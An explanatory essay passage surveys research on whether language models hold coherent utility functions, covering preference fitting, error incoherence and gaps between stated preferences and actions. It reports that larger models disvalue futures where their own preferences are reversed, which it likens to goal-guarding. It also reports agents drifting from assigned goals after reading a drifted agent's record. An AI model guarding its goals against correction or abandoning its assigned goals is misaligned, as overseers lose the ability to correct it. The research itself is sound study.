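Shopping experiments raise a similar question about what a change of wording conveys. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model was more likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248 per cent over the matching practical cue. This is hardly irrational, since someone buying a treat may well want something better. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised premium choices by only 36 per cent, but this result is better evidence against the theory, because it is hard to see why the source of the money should change which product is worth buying.

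### Five hundred states of the world

The best-known evidence that models have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and a model had to reply "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders, because models do not always give the same answer.

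They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Utilities fitted to some of these models' choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model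 and subject.

An accurate ranking does not show that a model maximises expected utility, because it does not cover gambles. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked models about lotteries. In the example above, a coin toss between x and y should have a utility of 0.5. If its variance is also 0.5, the model should choose the toss over y 69 per cent of the time, and x over the toss equally often. The gap between the utility of a lottery and the average utility of its outcomes shrank as models became more capable, including when they had to judge the probabilities for themselves, for instance in questions about a future election.

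This result is stronger than the one about cycles, because the method does not force the two numbers to agree. The scale of the fitted utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from choices among lotteries. But even as the average error shrinks, errors can be large on particular lotteries, such as those in which one option is certain.

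Forcing a model to choose between "A" and "B" can also make it hard to tell indifference from a gap in its preferences. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders and counted such answers as indifference. They found that this made the utilities predict other choices better, which supports their interpretation. However, a model with a gap in its preferences might answer in the same way. An experimenter could test for this by improving one option slightly. An indifferent model should then prefer that option, but a model with a gap may still have no preference.

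The most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o's utilities implied a trade of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. A critic who reran part of the study got a ratio of about 6 to 1 with the original wording, but only 1.4 to 1 when each option also stated that the people in the other option would die. The original question did not make clear that one group would die if the other was saved, so a model could treat it as a question about which news was better. A defender of the theory can therefore say that the two wordings describe different outcomes, but this makes the utilities much less useful, because we cannot infer whom the system would save from a ratio that applies to only one wording.

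Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem when models estimate what a person wants. If a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster, it should also estimate that the person would pay $15 to swap the toaster for the kettle. The models' answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. Because these are judgements about someone else's preferences, they do not refute claims about the model's own, but they matter to anyone who lets an AI agent shop for them.

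### A number inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for evidence that models represent utilities internally. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read about an outcome, and fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that estimated the outcome's utility from that activity. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

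This goes beyond the "as if" reading, under which Friedman's billiard player needs no equations in his head. But it does not show that a model has a goal, because a probe can find information that the model does not use when it chooses. A stronger test would be to change only the internal activity that the probe reads and check whether the choices change as predicted.

### What models learn from human writing

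Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people choose, as well as about how they should. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models new scenarios, so that they could not repeat published answers, and found patterns like those of prospect theory. It attributes these patterns to models picking up human judgement along with language. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), utility curves fitted to models' decisions about contracts always rose with profit. The models were less averse to risk when they had lost money, as prospect theory would suggest. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and more money later fitted a hyperbolic curve, which also fits people's choices well. Someone with such a curve may prefer the larger, later of two distant payments, then switch to the smaller one when it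 is about to arrive. Larger models fitted this curve better, so on this measure they were more like people and less consistent over time.

Some experiments test whether a model merely imitates human choices. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 with two invented currencies of equal value. In one condition, the models learned that people prefer 28 units of one currency to 26 units of the other. This is no evidence that people like the first currency more, because anyone would rather have 28 units than 26. A model that favoured the first currency afterwards would be imitating people without understanding them, and the title indicates that the researchers concluded the models did this.

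*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the St. Petersburg coin game to test whether models value the game coherently when its structure changes. If the game ends after at most four tosses, it pays 2 ducats on average, and a model that still offers 20 to play has probably remembered the usual answer.

Both kinds of copying may occur in the same model. It may use the average-payoff rule, which statistics textbooks teach, when a question looks like a statistics exercise, and show loss aversion, which is common in fiction about gamblers, when the question is told as a story. If so, the newest models may fit expected utility better partly because they are better at recognising exercises, and it would be a mistake to extend the result to situations that do not look like exercises.

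### Scattered errors

The studies of preferences suggest that models become more consistent as they become more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested an idea that points the other way, that more intelligent agents are harder to describe as pursuing a single goal. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

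Bias is the part of the error that recurs, as when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when all the errors are systematic and 1 when they are all erratic. Coherence in this sense is different from satisfying the axioms.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of erratic errors. The longer half of the attempts at each question was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were more scattered.

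The results for size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their erratic error (variance). They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

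Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has 3 and 5. Error-incoherence rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent, although the larger model has a fifth of the total error and half the variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a known correct answer, where training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias may come to dominate as models improve, which is the case that worried Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Erratic errors also do not show that a system's aim is erratic, just as a chess player who blunders differently in every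 game still wants to win each one.

### Answers and actions

Nearly all the evidence for consistent preferences comes from short questions. An experimenter lists the options and the model picks one, usually with no consequences. On a long task, a system has to find its own options, remember what it is doing and recover from its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it. Averaging many answers to a question reduces variance, but a system cannot average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file. The context of each choice also changes during a long task, as instructions, error messages and other agents' remarks accumulate.

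Mazeika and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text changes models' preferences by placing their questions inside long records of software repairs. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed, though the models were still answering only "A" or "B". Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This resembles Omohundro's claim that systems will guard their goals, but the researchers note that it does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

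When researchers compare answers with actions, they often find a gap:

- In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to care more about others and the environment when answering questions designed to measure their preferences. In strategic games they favoured their own payoff more than those answers predicted.
- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models that can say that players in a coordination game should take turns, or predict an opponent's next move, and then fail to act on it.
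- In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, models rated gains and losses asymmetrically, but their choices did not show the asymmetry.
- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its accurate rankings in behavioural experiments, and reports what its subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

The choices in the games may have another explanation, since a model's stated values for the outcomes can be accurate even if it plans badly or misjudges its opponent. For this reason, the paper on games tries to estimate preferences and imperfect choice together. An observer who wants to know what a system will do needs to predict both its preferences and how imperfectly it will act on them.

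*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results, worked out the trade-offs their choices implied, and found that these described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. This seems to favour inferring preferences from choices (the revealed-preference approach), at least within one kind of task. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), changing the information about the user in a prompt could greatly shift how much models seemed to value features of a hotel room. Some of that shift may be appropriate, because a travel agent should make different choices for different customers, but a utility function fitted under one prompt may still not hold under another.

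*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a system keeps a goal over a long task. Its agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted from it when the researchers started them with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. An agent with a fixed utility function for profit could learn from another trader's record but would have no reason to adopt that trader's aims. The models that drifted had kept to the goal when they started with a clean record, so testing them only that way would have led to a wrong prediction of their behaviour.
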